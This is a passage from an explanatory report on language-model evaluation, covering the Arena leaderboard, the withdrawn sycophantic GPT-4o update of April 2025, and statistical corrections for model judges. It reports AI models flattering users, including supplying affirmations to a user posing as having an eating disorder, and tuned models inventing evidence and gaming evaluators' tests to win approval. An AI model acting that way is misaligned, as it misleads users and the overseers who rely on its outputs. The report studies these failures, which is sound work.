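In the first case, the published model is no better than the other 49, and its score will tend to fall as new people vote on it. How fast it falls depends on how many old votes still count. If LMArena pools them with the new ones, an 11-point excess after 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 points after another 3,000, and to about 1 point after another 27,000. LMArena is therefore right that the effect of luck fades, but a company writes its launch announcement before that happens.

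In the second case, nearly all of the gain reflects a real preference for the chosen model among Arena's voters, and it won't fade with more votes from similar people. Singh and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gain a bias, but so does LMArena in writing that any non-trivial boost "has to come from substantial model improvements". A variant might win because it is more cheerful or better at the puzzles that Arena's visitors like to ask, yet be no more useful to a lawyer or a nurse.

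Singh and colleagues also worry that a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one. Suppose company A tests 20 variants with a spread of 25 points and publishes the best. Company B's variants are 30 points stronger on average, but it has no Arena data when it chooses which one to submit. A's published model will then usually rank higher, even though most of B's models would beat most of A's. That ranking would be correct for the two published models, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that A builds better models in general.

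The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much luck could have helped Meta. For 27 variants, m is about 2.0, so noise of 5 or 6 points would add 10 to 12 points to the best score. Neighbouring models in Cohere's tests were about 4 points apart, so at that spacing the gain would be worth about three places. The spacing near the top may have been different, but luck is very unlikely to explain a drop from second to 32nd. The customisation is a much better explanation. Singh and colleagues had no access to the 27 variants' scores, so it is unknown how much choosing among them contributed to the drop.

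Developers face the same problem when they choose between versions of a model during training. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions on 500 prompts each, against the same opponent, and each win rate has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the top-scoring version will appear about 4 points better than the average by chance. Retesting that version on new prompts removes this bias. To find out whether a real gain extends beyond one evaluation, the developer also needs different kinds of prompts and raters.

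### Training on Arena's data

A company can also train a model on the data it collects from Arena. Companies whose models appear in more battles collect more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%.

LMArena objects that open models' share was 40.9%, and that Singh and colleagues' figure of about 9% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The disagreement is mostly about what "open" means. Singh and colleagues count models with fully open licences separately from models that only have downloadable weights. Their figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

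Old prompts are useful because people ask the same things again. Of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. They used the same amount of training each time and changed only the share of examples that came from Arena battles. They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

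| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 26 percentage points, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The paper's abstract reports this as a relative gain of up to 112%.

LMArena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with a model judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on Arena. Singh and colleagues defend using Arena-Hard by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation was measured across models in general and may not hold for a model trained on data from the same source as the test. On the rating scale, raising the win rate against the same opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% is a gain of about 205 points. A gain that large from live voters would be surprising, and nobody has tested whether it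 would occur.

The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence of overfitting than they appear. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and don't generalise, but the Arena examples replaced data focused on following instructions, other languages, maths and code. The model may simply have become better at open-ended conversation, which a multiple-choice test of knowledge would not detect. A fairer test would have human raters judge responses to open-ended prompts from outside Arena. If the model improved only on Arena's prompts, it would have overfitted to Arena.

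Choosing variants by their Arena scores can have a similar effect without any training on Arena's data. This is a milder form of the reward over-optimisation OpenAI found with its Reddit summaries, because the company only picks from a few dozen variants instead of training directly against the score.

### What Arena has changed since

In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before release. The mark would stay until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. If the model already had 3,000 votes and LMArena pooled the old and new votes, 60% of the score's excess from luck would remain when the mark was removed.

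The rule Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has "enough fresh votes". It is broader because it has no ten-model threshold, but less precise because it doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses the problem Llama 4 exposed. A company can have a score published up to two weeks before a model's general release if it makes the model available on Arena. It must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

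Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of all the models it has retired.

Arena has not adopted the researchers' main recommendations to publish the score of every private variant and set a public limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time. Companies may still test several variants "subject to our system's constraints", see the results privately, and withdraw an unreleased model before testing is complete. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

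Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, proposed a footnote for each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. Readers could use the number of variants and the width of the confidence interval to estimate how many points luck could have added. The other variants' scores would show whether the developer had built a generally strong family of models or found one version that suited Arena's voters unusually well.

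## The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, including one with real users. On 28 April, OpenAI started withdrawing it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article that cites Bloomberg.

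### A reward for pleasing users

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback. According to its second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also included changes to memory and fresher data.

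Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simple example illustrates how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w, then

combined reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal

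| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each moved 20% of the weight towards pleasing users, each would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make training favour flattery. OpenAI did not disclose its actual weights or the results of removing each change individually, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

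### What the tests found

Before the release, OpenAI had three main sources of evidence about the model's behaviour. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model and OpenAI compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The third source was expert testers, experienced staff who spend time talking to each new model. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

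OpenAI gave positive numbers more weight than a vague unease about the update, and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The offline evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases failed because none of them measured sycophancy. The A/B test failed because OpenAI took users' approval, which the test may well have measured accurately, as evidence that the answers served them well. The test also used thumbs ratings, which were part of the training reward.

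More data would not have helped. Suppose 5% of rated conversations concern personal dilemmas, and flattery raises approval in these from 60% to 90% while approval everywhere else stays at 75%. Overall approval then rises from 74.25% to 75.75%. With 100,000 ratings for each model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is far too large to be due to chance. The developer would correctly conclude that users approved of the new model more often, but the whole gain would come from flattery.

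The expert testers gave the only pre-release warning that OpenAI describes. OpenAI's posts don't include how often testers had disliked changes that turned out to be fine, so they aren't enough to conclude that OpenAI should always follow such hunches.

### Approval without correctness

The GPT-4o case alone doesn't prove that people can prefer an answer that serves them worse, because OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and had no independent measure of which answers were better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a closely related claim on tasks with known answers.

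In the reading task, a small model answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. Experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

Wen and colleagues tuned the models with three different rewards. For reading, one reward model had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and another from Arena votes. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, which imitated the way students checked programs. Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs, but approval rose:

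| Reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the first run, 58.5% of the evaluators' verdicts were wrong after tuning, which is worse than chance. Their error rate rose by almost 16 percentage points while approval rose by only 6, so they must also have rejected more of the correct answers.

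The tuned reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untuned model's attempt.

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, so a few gullible evaluators can't account for these results. The students also spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, so they weren't making less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and their wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

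The models were small and are now old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The programming reward also had an obvious loophole that training could exploit. The run with Arena votes is the most relevant to preference tuning in general, because its reward came from ordinary votes on conversations. Even in that run, the evaluators were trying to find the right answer, so they were misled, like the crowdworkers who trusted assertive answers, rather than knowingly preferring a worse one.

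### Flattering advice

Personal advice can rarely be checked against a known correct answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead measured how flattering advice changed what people intended to do.

Researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster an average of 51% of the time. One person asked about leaving rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The Decoder reports that the most popular human reply told them to take it home, while GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up.

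The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that did one or the other. These are the estimated effects of flattery in the first and third experiments, in points on a seven-point scale:

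| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

People therefore gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. It is harder to tell whether that advice served them worse, because nobody in the third experiment determined who had been in the wrong, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng, Lee and colleagues also measured intentions rather than what people later did. Because they compared flattery with criticism, they can't separate the effects of the two.

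Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering model with a neutral one. People discussed personal problems with their assigned model in 12 sessions over three weeks. Those with the flattering model consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The researchers found no significant difference in emotional well-being or in time spent with other people.

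In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering model made participants no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict than a conversation with the neutral model did. Some of the effect that Cheng, Lee and colleagues found may therefore have come from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging models. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. There is strong evidence that people like flattery but weaker evidence that it harms them, and the effects measured over three weeks were small.

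### Who decides that an answer is worse?

A developer who overrides what users choose needs some other standard. OpenAI has published one, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues used the judgments of strangers. Meng (2026) accepted their main findings but raised questions about their method in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect a different amount of agreement from each.

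Wanting comfort is also not a mistake. People who chose the flattering model in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, so many probably knew what they were choosing. Short-term approval is still evidence. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users often know better than the company whether an answer dealt with their request.

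Overriding users' approval is easiest to justify when an answer fails by their own standard. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study wanted the right answer, so approving a wrong one was a mistake by that standard. Arena's factuality adjustment relies on similar reasoning. The justification is less clear for flattering advice, but participants in the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair". If they preferred it because they thought it was impartial, they might choose differently once they knew it took everyone's side. Ibrahim and colleagues propose testing whether such information changes people's choices.

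### Immediate preference, reflection and outcomes

A developer can ask whether users like an answer now, whether they still endorse it after thinking about it, and whether it led to a good result. Each requires a different measurement:

| What to measure | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate preference | Thumbs ratings, votes and side-by-side comparisons | Users haven't yet checked or acted on the answer |
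| Preference on reflection | Ask the same people again after a delay or with more information | People forget, drop out or change what they want |
| Later outcomes | Assign models at random and follow people for weeks | Slow and expensive, and someone must choose the outcomes |

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach with a browser extension. Eight people rated chatbot conversations immediately and again about 44 hours later on average, when a related email suggested that they might have acted on the advice. Trust ratings changed in 40 of 71 conversations, falling in 32. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described and only later learned that it had been repealed, so a rating given at the time of the answer could not have reflected the problem.

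This study mainly demonstrates the method. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but the reported p-value was 0.068, which suggests that the changes came from only a few people.

Showing people their own behaviour is another way to prompt reflection. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed the chat histories of 52 people and gave them reports on how often they had asked AI to make personal judgments for them. Participants had underestimated how often they did this, and many were unhappy about it and planned to do it less. Their considered view differed from their habits, although the reports may have led them to see the habit as bad.

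People's considered views can also be misleading. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important influence on whether they wanted AI help with writing, but urgency had almost no relation to their actual choices. The effort a task required predicted those choices best, so a developer who relied on stated preferences would have designed the product around the wrong factor.

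The verdict can also depend on when the evaluator asks the second question. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" by the preferences a person holds at some later time. If weeks of flattery have changed what someone wants from a conversation by then, they may sincerely endorse the flattery.

Outcomes avoid some of these problems, but small effects take many people to detect. The drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of that size four times in five takes about

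2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390

people in each group, all of whom must stay in the study for three weeks. No developer can do this after every change to a model. An occasional long study could still show which quick measurements predict later harm.

### Tests before release since 2025

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Results for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o later that year, include such tests. On Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, on the same site, lists a fall in sycophancy of 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.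 Counting sycophantic answers in a live test is a clear improvement on counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, though the result depends on the grader's criteria for sycophancy.

OpenAI now also tests for emotional reliance, in which a user becomes too dependent on the model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests, reports that Astra did better on these tests than GPT-5.6 Sol for users under 18.

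A model release in August 2026 again produced conflicting evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes long conversations between the company's models and simulated users who try to provoke bad responses. In conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for the previous model. But a live experiment found no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI released the model while promising to investigate the discrepancy.

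This time the live experiment tracked bad responses as well as what users liked, so it was better evidence than the 2025 A/B test. The live and offline results can both be right, because OpenAI built the offline conversations from unusually difficult cases. If such cases are rare, a live experiment could easily miss a threefold increase in failures among them.

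## Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A developer who uses a model judge can usually also afford a few hundred human verdicts, which can be used to estimate how far the judge's win rate is from the one people would give. This difference can be much larger than the sampling error. Kargi and Salinas (2026) note in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* that Gemini 2.5 wins 79% of comparisons on Arena-Hard with one judge and 49% with another, although each figure has a stated margin of only about two points.

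### A tie that looks like a win

Suppose a judge prefers a new model to its predecessor in 60% of comparisons. The developer has people judge some of the same pairs. Where people prefer the new model, the judge agrees with them 85% of the time. Where they prefer the old one, it agrees only 65% of the time. If people were evenly split on 1,000 prompts, this judge would produce the following verdicts:

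| | Judge prefers new | Judge prefers old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People prefer new** | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| **People prefer old** | 175 | 325 | 500 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The judge gives a 60% win rate to a model that people like no better than the old one. It makes 175 mistakes in the new model's favour and 75 against it, and the difference of 100 accounts for the whole apparent gain.

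To correct any such figure, let h be the human win rate, a the judge's agreement rate where people prefer the new model, and b its agreement rate where they prefer the old one. Then

judge's win rate = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − b)

and solving for h gives

h = (judge's win rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

In the example, this is (0.60 + 0.65 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.25/0.50, or 50%. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

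The denominator is also the factor by which the judge shrinks real differences. Here it is 0.5, so a five-point rise in the human win rate raises the judge's figure by only 2.5 points. Dividing by 0.5 restores the full difference but also doubles any error in the numerator.

This makes the corrected figure surprisingly imprecise. Suppose the judge compares 10,000 pairs and people judge 400 of the same kind, preferring each model 200 times. With p for the judge's win rate, n for the number of its verdicts, and m_new and m_old for the two groups of human verdicts, the standard error is approximately

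SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + h² × a(1 − a)/m_new + (1 − h)² × b(1 − b)/m_old] / (a + b − 1)

or 4.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 41.5% to 58.5%. If the developer had thrown away the judge's 10,000 verdicts and simply averaged the 400 human ones, the standard error would have been 2.5 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when this correction is more precise than using the human verdicts alone. If a and b are equal, both must be above about 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier.

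Lee and colleagues estimated the Chatbot Arena win rates of six older models with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. They used a tenth of the human votes to measure the judge's errors. Correcting for these errors brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, far too wide to detect a typical improvement from one version to the next.

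### Error rates from another comparison

Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every later model saves money, and Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's errors depend only on which answer people prefer. That assumption is hard to defend for win rates. If the evaluator shows every pair in both orders and the judge still makes more mistakes in the new model's favour, the judge must favour something about that model's answers, such as their length. The next model's answers may have more or less of that feature, so the judge's error rates may change.

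Suppose the developer measured the rates of 85% and 65% on last month's pair. This month's model uses more bullet points, which the judge favors, so the true rates are now 90% and 55%. People are again evenly split. The judge's win rate is 67.5%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 65%. The developer would announce a large improvement where there was none, believing the figure already accounted for the judge's bias.

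A judge's error rates also depend on how close the answers are in quality, so rates measured on a public benchmark with very unequal models will usually understate the judge's errors when it compares two versions of one model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly reuse can go wrong. The study had judges mark individual answers as right or wrong, so it concerns accuracy rather than win rates. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

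| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The value of a + b − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 0 means that the judge's marks carry no information. Using the same rates for both models more than doubled the error and produced an interval that wrongly ruled out any lead for Gemma. Using separate rates avoided this false certainty, but the result was too imprecise to use.

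Fiedler recommends checking whether a + b − 1 differs between the models before sharing error rates. That check would have given a clear warning in biology, but it wasn't enough in maths, where the two models were almost exactly equal and the judge's error rates did not differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The check also requires human labels for both models, so sharing error rates then saves much less labelling. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that lets the error rates vary between kinds of output, which should help if the developer knows which kinds the judge handles differently.

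### Prediction-powered inference

A safer method takes a new random sample of human verdicts for each comparison and doesn't estimate a and b at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set it out for scientific measurement in general in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a win rate, the estimate is

h = judge's average on all pairs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled pairs

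where a win for the new model counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Ties can count as 0.5. The second term estimates the judge's total bias, whatever its causes, whereas length control removes only the effect of length.

For example, the same judge might compare 10,000 pairs that people haven't judged and another 400, drawn at random from the same pool, that people have also judged. The judge prefers the new model on 60% of the 10,000. On the 400, the judge prefers the new model 240 times and people prefer it 200 times, so the human rate minus the judge's rate is −40/400, or −10 points. Adding this difference to the judge's 60% gives an estimated human preference rate of 50%.

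The variance has one part for each average:

variance = (variance of the judge's verdicts)/N + (variance of the differences)/n

Here N is 10,000 and n is 400. The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The difference is 0 on the 300 pairs where the judge and the people agree, −1 on the 70 where only the judge prefers the new model, and +1 on the 30 where only the people do. Its variance is 100/400 − 0.1² = 0.24. The total is 0.24/10,000 + 0.24/400 = 0.000624, and the standard error is its square root, 2.5 points.

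The corrected estimate is no more precise than one from the 400 human verdicts alone. The method removes the judge's bias, but this judge disagrees with people on a quarter of the pairs, so measuring its bias takes as many human verdicts as measuring the win rate directly.

*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by giving the judge's contribution a weight λ:

h = human average on the labelled pairs + λ × (judge's average on the other pairs − judge's average on the labelled pairs)

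With λ = 0, the estimate is the plain human average, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. The best value here is about 0.5. Suppose the labelled prompts happened to suit the new model, so that the judge preferred it on 62% of them and 60% of the rest. The formula would then lower the human average by one point to allow for that luck. The standard errors for this judge, and for a better one that agrees with people 90% of the time in both directions, are:

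| Method | Judge agrees 85% and 65% | Judge agrees 90% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human verdicts alone | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Misclassification correction | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| With the best weight λ | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the misclassification correction in large samples, and that the version with the best weight is as precise as possible for yes-or-no verdicts.

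Lee and colleagues prefer the misclassification correction because prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled sample comes from a different mix of comparisons than the current test, as a sample from last year might. This is a good reason not to reuse an old sample, but a developer comparing two versions can avoid this bias by labelling 400 pairs drawn at random from the current test.

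The human verdicts used for the correction must also be ones that weren't used to develop the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method's guarantee depends on predictions made independently of the data. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until it matches 400 human verdicts and then measures its bias on the same 400, the bias will look too small. A developer who improves the prompt this way needs a second sample of human verdicts to measure the bias.

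Even a valid method can give a poor estimate when the judge is bad. In Fiedler's biology test, the weighted version put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. The direction was right, but the interval narrowly excluded the true lead of 4.8 points. When a judge provides almost no information, λ falls towards zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labelled sample, so an unlucky sample could explain the error.

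### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that any correction of this kind can achieve. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, a sample of human labels can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels without a judge. More verdicts from the same judge can't raise this limit, because they don't reveal anything further about its bias.

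They then proved that the limit is at most two when the judge is no better at grading than the evaluated model is at its task. In that case, even a perfect correction saves no more than half the human labels. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly but rejects 50 right answers and accepts 50 wrong ones. Only half of the 100 answers it rejects are wrong, so its rejections are a poor guide to the model's mistakes, and each human label is worth at most 1.25 labels without the judge.

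The proof has several conditions:

- Each score is either 0 or 1, although a similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities.
- The developer chooses the items for human labelling at random.
- The estimate is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box.
- The judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own average score.

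If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Larger savings are therefore possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model judges a weak one.

For win rates, the last condition often fails. The "average score" is then the win rate, which is about 50% for two similar models, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The theorem doesn't limit the savings in such a comparison, but the judge's agreement with people still does. If people are evenly split and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. Detecting a true win rate of 55% four times in five takes about 780 human verdicts without a judge. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weight, it takes roughly:

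| Judge's agreement with people | Value of each human label | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 | 660 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 500 |
| 85% | 2.0 | 400 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 280 |

For two versions of one model, where agreement may be close to 70%, a judge would save only about one label in six. Published results are also modest. Dorner and colleagues found that adding GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench helped less than doubling the number of human labels would have, for all six models. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) reported gains of up to 50%, also with GPT-4. Newer judges may do better, but individual human votes are noisy, which limits how often any judge can agree with them.

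High agreement between the judge and humans doesn't guarantee that fewer human labels are needed, because much of it can arise by chance when one model is far stronger. If all of the agreement is due to chance, the correlation is zero and the judge's verdicts are useless for the correction. An uncorrected win rate can also be misleading despite high agreement. Dorner and colleagues prove that with 85% agreement the bias can be as large as 15 points in either direction, so two models could differ by almost 30 points and still be ranked in the wrong order.

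### Can a judge replace a human annotator?

Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025 for a related decision, whether a researcher may use a model in place of human annotators. At least three people label the same small set of items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person is closer to the others' labels. The researcher repeats this for each person, testing whether the model does at least as well as that person, within a margin that allows for its lower cost. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

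This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, which people don't reach either. But a judge can pass and still produce a biased win rate. Suppose three raters each make many mistakes in both directions, while the judge makes fewer mistakes but nearly all of them favour longer answers. The judge may match the group better than any one rater does. Over 10,000 comparisons, the raters' mistakes would largely cancel out, but the judge's would not. A developer could use the test to choose a judge, but would still need to correct its win rate.

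### Using votes on other models

Two methods from 2026 estimate a new model's rating without any human verdicts on that model. They rely on human votes about earlier ones.

Kargi and Salinas had eight judges score answers from 55 models on Chatbot Arena and compared the resulting ratings with those from human votes. The judges agreed poorly with people on individual battles, with kappas between 0.15 and 0.23. The judges still ranked the models well, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.98, because many of their errors cancelled out over hundreds of battles. But their ratings were off by 28 to 63 points on average, mostly because they exaggerated the gaps between strong and weak models.

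Kargi and Salinas traced much of the exaggeration to the way leaderboards count wins. If a judge scores two answers 9 and 8, the result counts as a full win, exactly like 8 against 2. They instead converted the score difference s into a probability,

P(A wins) = σ(β × s)

and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to these probabilities. The number β sets how quickly a larger score difference becomes a near-certain win. This cut the average error to 17.9 points, equivalent to a win rate of 52.6% instead of 50%.

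They then used the remaining errors to build an interval for a new model, a technique called conformal prediction:

1. For each earlier model, find the gap between its judge-based and human ratings, and divide it by the standard error of the judge-based rating.
2. Sort these ratios and pick the one that covers the desired share of models. With 54 earlier models and a 90% target, it is the 50th smallest.
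3. Multiply that ratio by the new model's standard error to get the margin on each side.

If the 50th ratio is 3 and the new model's standard error is 8 points, the margin is 24 points. Intervals built this way will contain the human rating for at least 90% of new models, provided the new models resemble the earlier ones. A model trained to score well with this judge might not resemble them, since its judge-based rating could be far more inflated than any in the original 54.

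Arena took a similar approach with AutoEval, which it launched on 30 July 2026 to score new models before enough people have voted on them. The company trains a reward model on millions of its own votes instead of prompting a general-purpose judge. It samples real prompts and answers from the site, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses the reward model to estimate the probability that the new answer would win. Arena combines these estimates with human votes on the other models to place the new one on its usual scale. The website labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough human votes arrive.

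Training on votes calibrates the reward model to Arena's voters in general, including how often they declare ties. But nothing corrects the errors it makes specifically in judging the new model until people vote on that model.

To test the scores, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to every model released afterwards. The AutoEval scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the later human scores, and most fell within the human scores' confidence intervals. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was more than 15 points. This is a strong result because a 10-point gap means a win rate of only 51.4%, and testing on later models makes it much more convincing than a fit to old data.

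The test doesn't show how AutoEval would perform if developers trained against it or a similar reward model. Such training could inflate its scores, as happened with OpenAI's Reddit summaries. Arena also has to keep retraining its model because voters' preferences change.

### What judges can supply without people

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use no human labels at all in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. They have several judges compare many models and add one number for each judge, γ, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

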